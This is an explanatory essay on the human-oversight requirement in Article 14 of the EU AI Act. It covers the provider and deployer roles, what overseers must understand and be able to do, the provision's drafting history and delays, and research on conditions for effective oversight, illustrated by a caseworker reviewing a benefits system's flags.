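# Understanding an AI system well enough to oversee it: the requirement in the EU AI Act and in standards

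## Who oversees a high-risk AI system, and which rules apply?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its most detailed rules are for "high-risk" AI systems, broadly those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. One of these rules, Article 14 on human oversight, requires whoever puts a high-risk system on the market to design it so that the people who oversee it can understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output and overrule it.

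Suppose a public office that pays sickness benefit has bought an AI system to go through incoming claims and flag some for refusal. A caseworker reviews each flagged claim before the office decides. *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples on the European Commission's help site for the Act, describes almost the same arrangement. In that example, the system looks for irregularities and signs of fraud, and a human case handler takes over once it has flagged an application.

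The software company in this case is the *provider*, which Article 3 of the Act defines as any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, for money or for free. The office is the *deployer*, because it uses the system under its own authority and not for private purposes. The caseworker is the *overseer*, the person the office has assigned to oversee the system. The person who claimed the benefit is the *affected person*. The Act defines provider and deployer but not overseer or affected person, although Article 2 expressly brings affected persons in the Union within its scope. The exact definitions are in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act.

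One body can hold two of these roles. If the office had hired a contractor to build the system and then put it into service under the office's own name, the office would be both provider and deployer, with the duties of both. *Label Me This* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, explains that the Commission's November 2026 guidelines on the Act's transparency rules link the term "deployer" to responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used, and do not require technical control. On that reading, an office that uses the software through a browser, while everything runs on the provider's servers, is still the deployer.

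The 2021 proposal called the deployer the "user" and defined it in almost the same way. Older commentary on Article 14 therefore refers to the "user", which a reader will naturally take to mean the caseworker, although the duty lay on the office.

"Operator" is even more confusing, because to an engineer it means the person running a machine. In the Act it covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives (who act in the EU on a provider's behalf). An operator in this sense is usually a company or a public body, and the caseworker is not one. From here on, "operator" has only the Act's meaning, and "overseer" means the person at the screen.

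### What makes a system high-risk

The European Commission's introductory web page *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are lawful only if they meet the Act's requirements. Chatbots and similar systems are mostly subject to disclosure duties, and most AI falls into the lowest level, which has hardly any duties.

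An AI system can enter the high-risk category by two routes, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat separately. The first covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act, such as AI in a medical device or a lift, provided that the product must pass an assessment by an outside body. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The sickness-benefit system falls under Annex III because point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits.

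Annex III classifies systems by their use, so the same technology can be covered in one case and not in another. If a private health insurer bought similar software to check whether a claim is valid under its policy, the European Commission would place that system outside Annex III, because for health and life insurance the annex covers only risk assessment and pricing.

The system is high-risk even though a caseworker decides whether to refuse a claim. The Commission reasons that the flag determines which claims face extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal, so the system affects access to the benefit whoever makes the final decision. The same reasoning applies to hiring. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) notes that having a human formally take the final decision will not necessarily keep a system out of the high-risk category.

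Some related tools are not high-risk. A system that only works out which official should handle an application is outside point 5(a). A system that summarises medical reports for a case handler falls within it, but is exempt as a narrow procedural task because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A chatbot that tells the case handler an applicant's age is exempt on the same basis, but one that answers legal questions about the particular applicant's eligibility is high-risk. The exception for summaries rests on the assumption that the case handler reads the reports and not just the summary.

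None of these examples is binding. The Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Lawyers were still calling them a draft in mid-November. National authorities will probably follow them, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out.

### A law about products

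For high-risk systems, the AI Act works much like European product-safety law. A toy manufacturer, for example, must make a toy that meets certain requirements, demonstrate that it does, and put the CE mark on it before selling it. Importers and distributors also have duties. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act contains the requirements for the system, such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Section 3 contains the duties of those who supply and use it.

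A provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that its system meets the requirements, and European standards, where they exist, can make this easier to show. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside body in the assessment, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. The company that sells the sickness-benefit system would therefore assess its own product.

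Article 14 is one of the requirements on the product, which is a slightly odd place for a rule about human understanding. It means that the company selling the software to the caseworker's employer must design it so that she can understand it. Article 26 separately requires her employer to choose competent people and give them authority to act.

### When the rules apply

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. Under the original Act it would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to products under the laws in Annex I. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, and Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, reported that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat from rules barely a year old. The Parliament and the Council still agreed to the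 delay. Their amending regulation, commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. These dates are fixed and do not depend on the publication of standards, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan for another extension. Until December 2027, the office with the sickness-benefit system has only a general duty under the Act to support its staff's understanding of AI ("AI literacy"). This duty has applied since 2 February 2025, and the amendment softened it.

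The amendment also removed machinery from the group of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the remaining products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where the product's own law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. How much of Article 14 will apply is therefore less certain for a surgeon who works with an AI-assisted robot than for the caseworker.

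According to the recitals of the amending regulation, the European Union's legislators delayed the rules because the technical standards that were to help providers comply and the national authorities that were to supervise them were not ready in time. The legislators argued that keeping the original date would have added costs that outweighed its benefits. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that the Parliament's staff updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the technical standards in May 2023, and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A standard on quality management came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

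In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli, who helped to negotiate the Act, argues that it could legally have applied without standards, because they are voluntary and a provider can prove compliance in other ways. Caroli argues that the Act could not have worked without national enforcement bodies, and blames the member states for the lack of them. This seems right on the law, and it means that the usual account, in which Europe was willing but slow standards committees held it up, is incomplete. Some governments have since caught up. Germany, for example, had passed its enforcement law by November 2026 and made its Federal Network Agency the central supervisor.

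In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that sixteen more months will not fix the main problem with the standards, which is that they have to serve sectors as different as healthcare, policing and education. A text workable for one sector, she says, will be close to meaningless for another. The worry has some force for human oversight, since what a caseworker needs to know about a benefits system has little in common with what a surgeon needs to know about a robot.

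### Systems already on the market

For the many high-risk systems already in use, Article 111(2), the rule on older systems, matters more than the start date. If a provider placed a system on the market or put it into service before the date the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act covers the system only if its design changes significantly after that date. The rule applies to "operators", which in the Act includes deployers as well as providers. An employer using an older system without such changes therefore has no duty under the Act to appoint competent overseers for it.

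Under the amending regulation, the test applies to the type and model of the system, and the date that matters is that of the first unit. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a CV-sorting tool in November 2027, it may keep selling the tool to new customers in 2029 or 2035 without further certification, as long as the design does not change.

The exemption is temporary for systems intended for use by public authorities. Providers and deployers of these high-risk systems must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. Until then, the caseworker could spend more than three and a half years working with a system that nobody had to make understandable to her. For a recruiter using the CV tool, the exemption has no end date.

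Critics object to this provision most. Soares (2026) collected their views in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* in April 2026, while the text was still under negotiation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a "loophole" and warned that the delay gives companies a reason to rush their riskiest systems to market, since those face the most obligations. Caroli gave hiring software as an example of a system that might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected that a large part of the high-risk systems on the market before December 2027 would never have to comply, though he gave no figures.

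In defence of the rule, a company that sold a lawful product can fairly object to new design requirements for it afterwards, and the recitals present the clarification as giving providers enough time and clear rules. The size of the gap depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A system from before the start date will usually have had no such assessment, so there is nothing to compare the change with.

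Software changes often, so many older systems may come under the Act within a few years, whatever their vendors intend. But a vendor that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to keep its updates small. It also has a reason to leave a confusing review screen alone, because a redesign that helped the overseer might count as the change that brings the whole product under the Act.

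## What does the AI Act require an overseer to understand?

If a system comes under the Act, Article 14(1) requires its provider to design it, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, and the amendment that delayed the high-risk rules did not change it.

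Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from the system's intended use or from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The caseworker in the sickness-benefit office is there to protect claimants from a wrongful refusal, whether or not she also helps the office catch fraud. Foreseeable misuse in her office might include treating every flag as a decision because the queue is long.

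Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system when technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the benefits software could prevent a caseworker from refusing a claim until they have opened the claimant's medical file. The provider could also use the manual to instruct the office to limit how many flagged claims one person reviews in a day. In both cases, the provider has to identify the measure before it sells the system, which is difficult for a company that may never have seen the office.

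*Recital 73*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has operational limits it cannot override and that it responds to "the human operator". That phrase must mean the person at the controls, not an operator in the Act's sense. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

The recital also calls for mechanisms that guide and inform the overseer. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article by Andrews for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes these as help in deciding when to intervene. Under the recital, the oversight measures should also guarantee that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for this, which makes more sense, since a software company can hardly guarantee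 the competence of its customer's staff.

### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 contains the requirement to understand. The provider must supply the system in such a way that, "as appropriate and proportionate", the overseers are "enabled":

- (a) to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor its operation, in part to detect and deal with anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance;
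- (b) to remain aware that people may rely, or rely too much, on automated output (automation bias), in particular where the system informs a human decision;
- (c) to "correctly interpret" the output, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools and methods;
- (d) to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) to intervene in its operation, or to stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

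Ability (a) concerns the system in general. The caseworker needs to know what the software does well, where it goes wrong and what information it cannot use. For example, its developers may have had few claims for rare illnesses to train it on, or it may be unable to read handwritten letters from doctors. To monitor the system for unexpected performance, she also needs to know roughly how it normally behaves, such as how many claims it flags in a week and how often her colleagues overturn a flag. If the share of flagged claims doubles after a software update, she should be able to tell that something may be wrong.

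Ability (c) concerns the individual output. Suppose a claim has a score of 80. The score might mean that 80 out of 100 such claims turn out to be irregular. It might instead mean that the claim looks more suspicious than 80 per cent of the others, in which case it is probably honest. If one claim in fifty is irregular, at least nine in ten of the claims in the most suspicious fifth are honest, however good the ranking is. A caseworker who knows the system's weaknesses well could still misread the score.

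The word "correctly" implies that there is a right reading of the score, and that the provider knows it, having designed the score. Interpretation tools appear in the clause only as an example of what the overseer may take into account, so the clause does not clearly oblige a provider to supply a method of explanation, such as a list of the factors that weighed most in a result. If the meaning of the score is plain without such a method, the provider has arguably done enough.

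Abilities (d) and (e) are about control, but they depend on understanding, because a caseworker who cannot tell a good flag from a bad one has no reason to override either. What counts as a safe state varies, but for the benefits system it probably means that claims go back to the ordinary queue. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures*, a guide hosted by Harvard University, uses the example of AI-HOKS, a system in Helsinki that identifies students who need extra support. The guide recommends that engineers build the AI as a removable module, so that teachers and students can still reach their data when someone switches it off.

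Under Article 14, overseers must be "enabled" to understand the system, so the provider must make that understanding possible when it supplies the system. The article places no duty on the overseer. On its plain wording, a provider that supplies a clear screen and manual has complied even if the overseer ignores both.

"As appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities, so a provider may do less where less is at stake. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, call proportionality the decisive criterion in the legislative process. But they add that every system subject to the requirement is already high-risk, which leaves little room for light measures.

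"Properly" most naturally means well enough to oversee the system. "Relevant" limits the requirement to the capacities and limitations that matter for that oversight. The provider is the first to judge what is relevant, and it has the least interest of any party in a long list of limitations.

### From "fully" to "properly"

The Commission's first AI strategy, in 2018, did not mention human oversight, but Griesel and Matschak recount that it did propose that people should be able to retrace the steps of a system's decisions, or at least the basis for them. This came closer to knowing how a system works inside than anything in the final article. The Commission's expert group on AI then treated oversight as one safeguard among several, so that intensive testing could make up for weaker oversight. A White Paper in 2020 listed possible measures, including human review before or after an output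 takes effect and the power to switch off a running system.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 turned these ideas into a draft Article 14 with the same five abilities. Abilities (b) and (d) changed little before the final text. The other three had small changes in wording that affect how much an overseer has to know.

| | 2021 proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
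| (a) | "fully understand the capacities and limitations"; overseers can address signs of trouble "as soon as possible" | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations"; no reference to speed |
| (c) | overseers take into account "in particular the characteristics of the system" and the interpretation tools | overseers take into account, "for example", the interpretation tools |
| (e) | a stop button or similar procedure | a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state" |

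In 2022, the French and Czech presidencies of the Council each proposed two sets of amendments that touched on human oversight. According to Griesel and Matschak, the Parliament included most of them in its own amendments of June 2023, and the two institutions then negotiated the final wording with the Commission.

Recital 73 does not explain why "fully" was replaced. The likely reason is that a provider has to declare that its product meets every requirement, and no provider could honestly have declared that a caseworker would fully understand a large neural network. Even the engineers who train one do not fully understand its capacities and limitations.

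The adopted wording makes a breach harder to prove. Under the 2021 wording, a claimant's lawyer could have argued that any flaw the caseworker had not known about proved a breach. The lawyer must now also show that the flaw was relevant and that proper understanding would have included it. The legislators also dropped "the characteristics of the system" from ability (c), the phrase that most directly linked interpreting the output to understanding the system itself.

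Replacing "fully" may have weakened the requirement less in practice than it seems, because readers of the proposal did not take the word literally. The Harvard-hosted guide suggests meeting the 2021 version of ability (a) by training teachers on what outputs to expect and by providing counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the system to give a different result, for instance that it would not have flagged a student if they had had five fewer absences. The guide recommends these explanations because people can use them without understanding the algorithm.

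### What the article leaves out

Abilities (a) and (c) in Article 14(4) call for behavioural understanding, which means knowing what a system does, how well it does it and when it fails. Nothing in the paragraph requires the caseworker to have mechanistic understanding, or knowledge of how the system computes its output. Similarly, a doctor can prescribe a drug safely using trial results and a list of side effects, without knowing exactly how the drug works.

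Not everyone separates the two kinds of understanding so neatly. Cornelia Kutterer, a research fellow at the Université Grenoble Alpes, told Andrews that training and second-guessing will be difficult when nobody can understand how a technology reaches its decisions. She expects the Act to push developers to do more research on the problem. Her concern seems right for new kinds of failure, since past performance is a poor guide to those. But her argument is about what would help overseers, and the legislators did not write it into the article.

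Article 14 also does not require proof that a particular overseer has understood anything, and it sets no test, certificate or minimum score. The Act does not define "effective" in general terms, although the requirement in paragraph 1 depends mainly on that word. Lawyers disagree about how to fill these gaps.

### Can anyone be required to be aware?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the provision on ability (b) is the first in EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and they point out that the Act mentions no other. The drafting history hardly explains why the Act includes this one. The European Parliament had cited experiments in which people's confidence in a system gave it more autonomy than its designers intended, but the final recitals do not mention them.

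Under the adopted text of the AI Act, the provider only has to enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias & the Proposal of the EU-Regulation on AI* (2022) describes the clause as an obligation to be aware of that bias. Such an obligation would be strange if it fell on the overseer, because nobody can be aware on command, and people who rely too much on a system usually do not notice it.

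On a narrow reading, a warning in the manual or on the screen would be enough. Providers can comply with such a duty, and inspectors can check that they have. It also doesn't make providers responsible for what another organisation's employees actually understand.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect many providers to take the narrow reading, and they reject it. They argue that because paragraph 1 requires effective oversight, the awareness measures must legally be effective too. In their view, the requirement would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether a warning worked. The occurrence of automation bias could then be evidence that the provider had failed in its duty, and the provider could face a substantial fine.

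They acknowledge that a provider controls the interface and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, tiredness, training and the work environment, which the deployer controls or at least influences. They would therefore read a duty to enable awareness into Article 26 as well, so that the benefits office shares the responsibility. A provider that wants to avoid blame could also overcorrect by designing a screen that casts doubt on every output. The overseer might then reject good recommendations, which would harm the people they concern.

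Proving bias is even harder, because one bad decision is rarely enough to show that bias caused it, and re-enacting an office's work as an experiment would be too expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for example, check time stamps for signs that an overseer was not paying attention.

Even an expert needs to know what the unbiased decision would have been. Suppose the provider of a hiring tool states that it selects women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. From ten men and ten women, the tool picks four men and three women for interview, a ratio of 75 per cent. An overseer who lets this pass may have trusted the tool too much, or he may have reasoned that one more woman would have closed the gap and that a difference of one person shows little. The provider's threshold does not settle the matter, since EU discrimination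 law depends on context and relies less on statistics.

The narrow reading fits the wording of ability (b) better, while Laux and Ruschemeier's reading fits paragraph 1 better. The most defensible position is probably between the two. When a provider sells the system, it should have to show that it had good reason to expect its measures to work on the kind of people who will oversee the system. It should not have to answer for every overseer who relies on the system too much.

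### What counts as effective

Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, described the 2021 proposal as the first general and sharply worded requirement for human oversight of AI in European law, and asked what people must oversee, when, and who must do it. The adopted text is fairly clear that the people assigned to oversight carry it out while the system is in use. It is less clear about what they oversee. Ability (a) concerns the system's operation and ability (c) its outputs. Under paragraph 2, both serve to protect fundamental rights, which even an accurate output can violate.

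Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden, has written a commentary on Article 14 that analyses "effective" oversight in terms of the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises the commentary and an interview with her. On this account, understanding is necessary but far from sufficient. A caseworker who understands the software perfectly does not oversee it effectively if they have two minutes for each claim and a manager who dislikes overrides. Fink describes civil servants as set up for failure when they are formally responsible but lack the time or understanding to influence a decision.

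Fink also argues that oversight works best when its goals are clear in advance and match what people are good at. In her view, people are not very good at checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate, but are better at giving the person affected a hearing. If she is right, Article 14 has a design problem, because abilities (a) and (c) prepare the overseer largely for checking output, and the article does not mention listening to the person affected.

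*Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the proposal, recommended that Article 14 acknowledge how often people cannot judge an algorithm's recommendations, and called for empirical tests of whether human oversight is suited to preventing harm. The adopted article covers the tendency to rely on a system too much, but not the inability to tell whether the system is right. A warning about automation bias does not help a caseworker who is alert but still cannot tell. Laux's earlier article, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, adds that overseers may have bad incentives, which better understanding would not fix.

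In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor an AI system and intervene in order to "substantially reduce" the risks it creates. They concede that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" from which to work out what "substantially" requires.

There is a fair argument for leaving "effective" oversight undefined, since no single threshold would suit uses as different as hiring and surgery. The argument against is that a company that sells benefits software assesses its own product, so it initially decides what effective oversight of that product means.

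### A person in every decision, or a person who can step in

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires something other than the common picture of human oversight, in which a person approves each decision. They distinguish a gate, a person without whom the process cannot produce a decision, from a switch, a person who can stop the process or change its result but is not needed for it to run. In their example, a self-driving car asks the driver to confirm each lane change (a gate) but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (a switch). Emergency braking happens too fast for either, so people can influence it only by adjusting its settings beforehand.

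Baum and Laux classify oversight in the legal sense as a kind of switch, because it means monitoring a process from outside and correcting it. Someone who must click "approve" before anything happens is part of the process, and if she clicks without thinking, she is not overseeing it. They believe a well-prepared person with the power to step in may protect people better than a compulsory approval given without thought. Such an approval could still formally satisfy the data protection rule against fully automated decisions (Article 22 of the GDPR).

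The other view also has support. In 2021 the Commission wrote that a human should always make the final decision in law enforcement, migration and asylum, as Griesel and Matschak report. Courts may well assign oversight to the judges who use a system, and *Judges-in-the-loop* examines what happens when judges who review every output become the system's overseers under the Act. Ability (b) also gives special weight to systems that make recommendations for people to decide on.

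Paragraph 5 is the best evidence within the article that the general measures do not require a person in every decision. It covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement applies "in addition" to the general measures, and much of it would be unnecessary if they already required a person in every decision.

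Article 14 does not generally require a human to decide each case, and having one do so is not enough to satisfy it. Even the double check does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect, because police and border forces are among the most obvious users of face recognition.

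The caseworker has both roles. She checks every claim the system flags, and she is also supposed to notice when the system itself goes wrong. Baum and Laux warn that this combination invites conflicts of interest and automation bias, and makes critical distance harder to keep. They suggest that someone independent should look at patterns across many decisions, or that the software should point out where the overseer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. In the benefits office, the independent reviewer might be the only person who ever looks at the claims the system did not flag.

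As in the sickness-benefit example, a system stays high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, only the system's intended purpose counts, and adding a person does not change that purpose. The provider must provide for human oversight because the system is high-risk.

Human involvement can matter at a later step, when a provider seeks to exempt a system that falls under Annex III. The provider must show that the system only performs, for example, a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. The human's role can help show that the task is as narrow as the provider claims, but the Commission adds that requiring human involvement is not enough to obtain the exemption.

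The European Commission plans to adopt the final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. These guidelines cover only classification, but the Commission has announced others on how to comply with the high-risk requirements, and those may settle some of the disputes over Article 14.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in the exemption, which assumes that a system that merely supports a human decision does not unduly influence it. Automation bias is a reason to doubt that assumption. Because Article 14 does not apply to an exempt system, its provider has no duty to enable the person using it to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to check for automation bias before they exempt a system from the high-risk rules.

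## What does it take to understand a system well enough to oversee it?

If understanding a system "properly" means understanding it well enough to oversee it, how much understanding is needed depends on what oversight is for. Overseers are meant to prevent harm, so they must be able to tell when to step in and what stepping in will do. The caseworker in the benefits office, for example, has to recognise most of the claims the software flags wrongly and know whether clearing a flag releases the money.

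### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also start from the purpose. They are computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers who take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has all of the following:

- *causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
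- *epistemic access*: she has sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she must decide;
- *self-control*: she can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out;
- *fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risks, while giving other people's interests their due weight.

By this account, epistemic access requires an overseer to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can influence it, what each intervention would cause and which of those effects would be best. In the benefits office, the caseworker would have to know that a flag holds up payment and that a claimant without savings may then miss the rent. She would also have to know that she can clear the flag herself, which takes effect the same day, or send the file to a medical officer, which takes six weeks. None of these facts is about the software's inner workings. Some of the knowledge may be social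 or cultural, such as how doctors in another country write sick notes. An overseer's knowledge need only be good enough for the purpose.

Removing the conditions one at a time shows why each is needed. Suppose the caseworker sees that a flag is wrong and clears it, but the payment software reads the original flag and withholds the money anyway. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, like a stop button that does not work. Training her on the system would not help. If her override works but her screen shows only the word "flagged", with no file and no error rate, she can reverse any result but has to guess which ones to reverse.

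Self-control can fail because the work is dull. Someone who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles may have so little to do that their mind wanders, and the caseworker's may too by the ninetieth flag of the day. A worker who hits the stop button by reflex when a robot is about to injure a colleague still counts as self-controlled, so acting quickly is not in itself a failure. The paper's example of bad intentions is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides high rankings for people of colour. He may understand the system very well, which makes him more dangerous. A caseworker whose manager rewards refusals has a milder version of the same conflict.

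On this account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The caseworker whose screen shows only "flagged" is therefore not morally to blame for the wrong refusals, even if her name is on the letters, though the law may assign responsibility differently.

The conditions match Article 14(4) fairly well. Abilities (a) and (c), understanding the system and interpreting its output, require epistemic access. Abilities (d) and (e), overriding and stopping the system, require causal power and self-control, while awareness of automation bias involves both epistemic access and self-control. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart because the Act regulates people's actions rather than their motives. Sterz and colleagues also find a gap in the article, which mentions the system's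 output but never its input. A caseworker may read a score correctly but misjudge the claim because she does not know the software never received the second page of the doctor's letter. A generous reading of "relevant limitations" in ability (a) would cover this, but it would have been better to state it explicitly.

### Objections and refinements

The weakness of the account is the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues defend it because a factory robot and a hiring tool call for different amounts of knowledge, but they leave open how much is enough in a given case. If knowledge is sufficient when it is enough to reduce the risk, nobody can establish that an overseer has epistemic access without first finding out whether she reduces the risk. The four conditions are therefore useful as design goals but a poor test of whether a provider has met them. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test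 for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see no easy test, because checklists are simple but may not work and experiments are expensive.

A later framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, replaces "sufficient knowledge" with three smaller questions: whether the relevant information is available to the overseer, whether she detects it, and whether she interprets it correctly. Each failure ends in a wrong refusal, so they look the same from outside, but they have different remedies. If the screen leaves out the doctor's letter, the provider must add it. If the letter is there but behind three menus, the screen needs a new layout. If she reads the letter but misunderstands how the software used it, she needs training or better instructions.

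Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by its results: whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, similarly calls oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). Results are more convincing evidence than conditions, but conditions are easier to use in a product law because a provider has to show compliance before any results exist. Good results can also be luck, since a careless caseworker can have a good year if the software happens to make few mistakes.

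Understanding can also be spread over several people. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who watch single outputs, people who look at aggregate behaviour over weeks, and people who enforce rules and contracts. The caseworker, who sees one file at a time, cannot tell that the software flags claimants from one district twice as often as those from other districts, but somebody with the monthly figures can.

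Aggregate patterns matter even more for AI agents, which carry out many small actions on their own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical secretary agent that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them fall on students, whose supervision she cares about. The paper concludes that people must also exercise oversight beforehand, by setting rules, limits and conditions under which the agent hands control back. It draws on a philosophical theory of "meaningful human control", which requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand its capabilities and be in a position to take responsibility. Article 14(4) is stricter about who must have this understanding. An office may assign oversight to several people, but the knowledge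 must be available to them, not just to an expert at the vendor.

The four conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that, in a scenario ending in a drone crash, overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one. Taking away an overseer's causal power may therefore weaken her epistemic access, or at least her sense of having it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, saw a link between knowledge and motivation. They asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or under 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for undeserved points where they knew the system was weak. Knowing where a system fails lets an overseer direct limited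 attention well, and may also keep her motivated.

### Knowing what a system does and how it works

Psychologists and philosophers draw a distinction similar to the one between behavioural and mechanistic understanding. *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, by Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, uses the example of an alarm clock. One can predict that it will beep either from its circuits or by assuming that it works as its designers intended. The second way is quicker and serves most people well, but it is not enough for an overseer, whose job is to doubt that assumption. Behavioural understanding therefore has to include knowing how the system fails. The owner of an old clock may know, without ever having opened it, that it loses five minutes a week and stays silent when the battery is low.

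Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call the picture of a device in someone's head a *mental model*. The person can use it to predict what the device will do, though it may be incomplete or wrong. *Mental models*, a set of UC Irvine course notes, distinguishes models of what a device does, which suit everyday use, from models of how its parts fit together, which help when it breaks down and are hard to learn from use alone. Since oversight is largely about breakdowns, this seems to be a reason to teach overseers how the system's parts fit together.

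An old experiment shows that knowing a little about how a system works may be enough. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) taught 40 people to make a light flash on a small control panel, including what to do when it malfunctioned. Half learned the steps by rote. The others were first told that the panel fired the weapons of the starship in *Star Trek*, and studied a diagram of how energy flowed between its components. They then learned the same steps faster, remembered them better a week later and found shortcuts far more often. The typical gain was about 20 per cent. In a second study, participants had to work out the steps themselves. Those with the diagram reasoned from it, while the others relied mostly on trial and error.

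The diagram did not explain how any component worked, and the starship was fictional. Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps only if it lets people infer what to do, and that this knowledge can be very superficial. Nearly everyone can make an international call without knowing how the telephone network operates. However, the panel had only a few parts, and they behaved exactly as drawn, unlike software that has learned from data. Its users also had to operate a device rather than judge whether someone else's decision was right.

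Still, the idea carries over to the benefits office. Suppose the provider tells the caseworker that the software turns scanned letters into text, compares the dates with the employer's records and computes a score from the differences. She can now predict that a smudged date will produce a wrong flag, even if no one has told her about such a case. Her mechanistic understanding is limited, since she knows only roughly what information the software uses and in what order.

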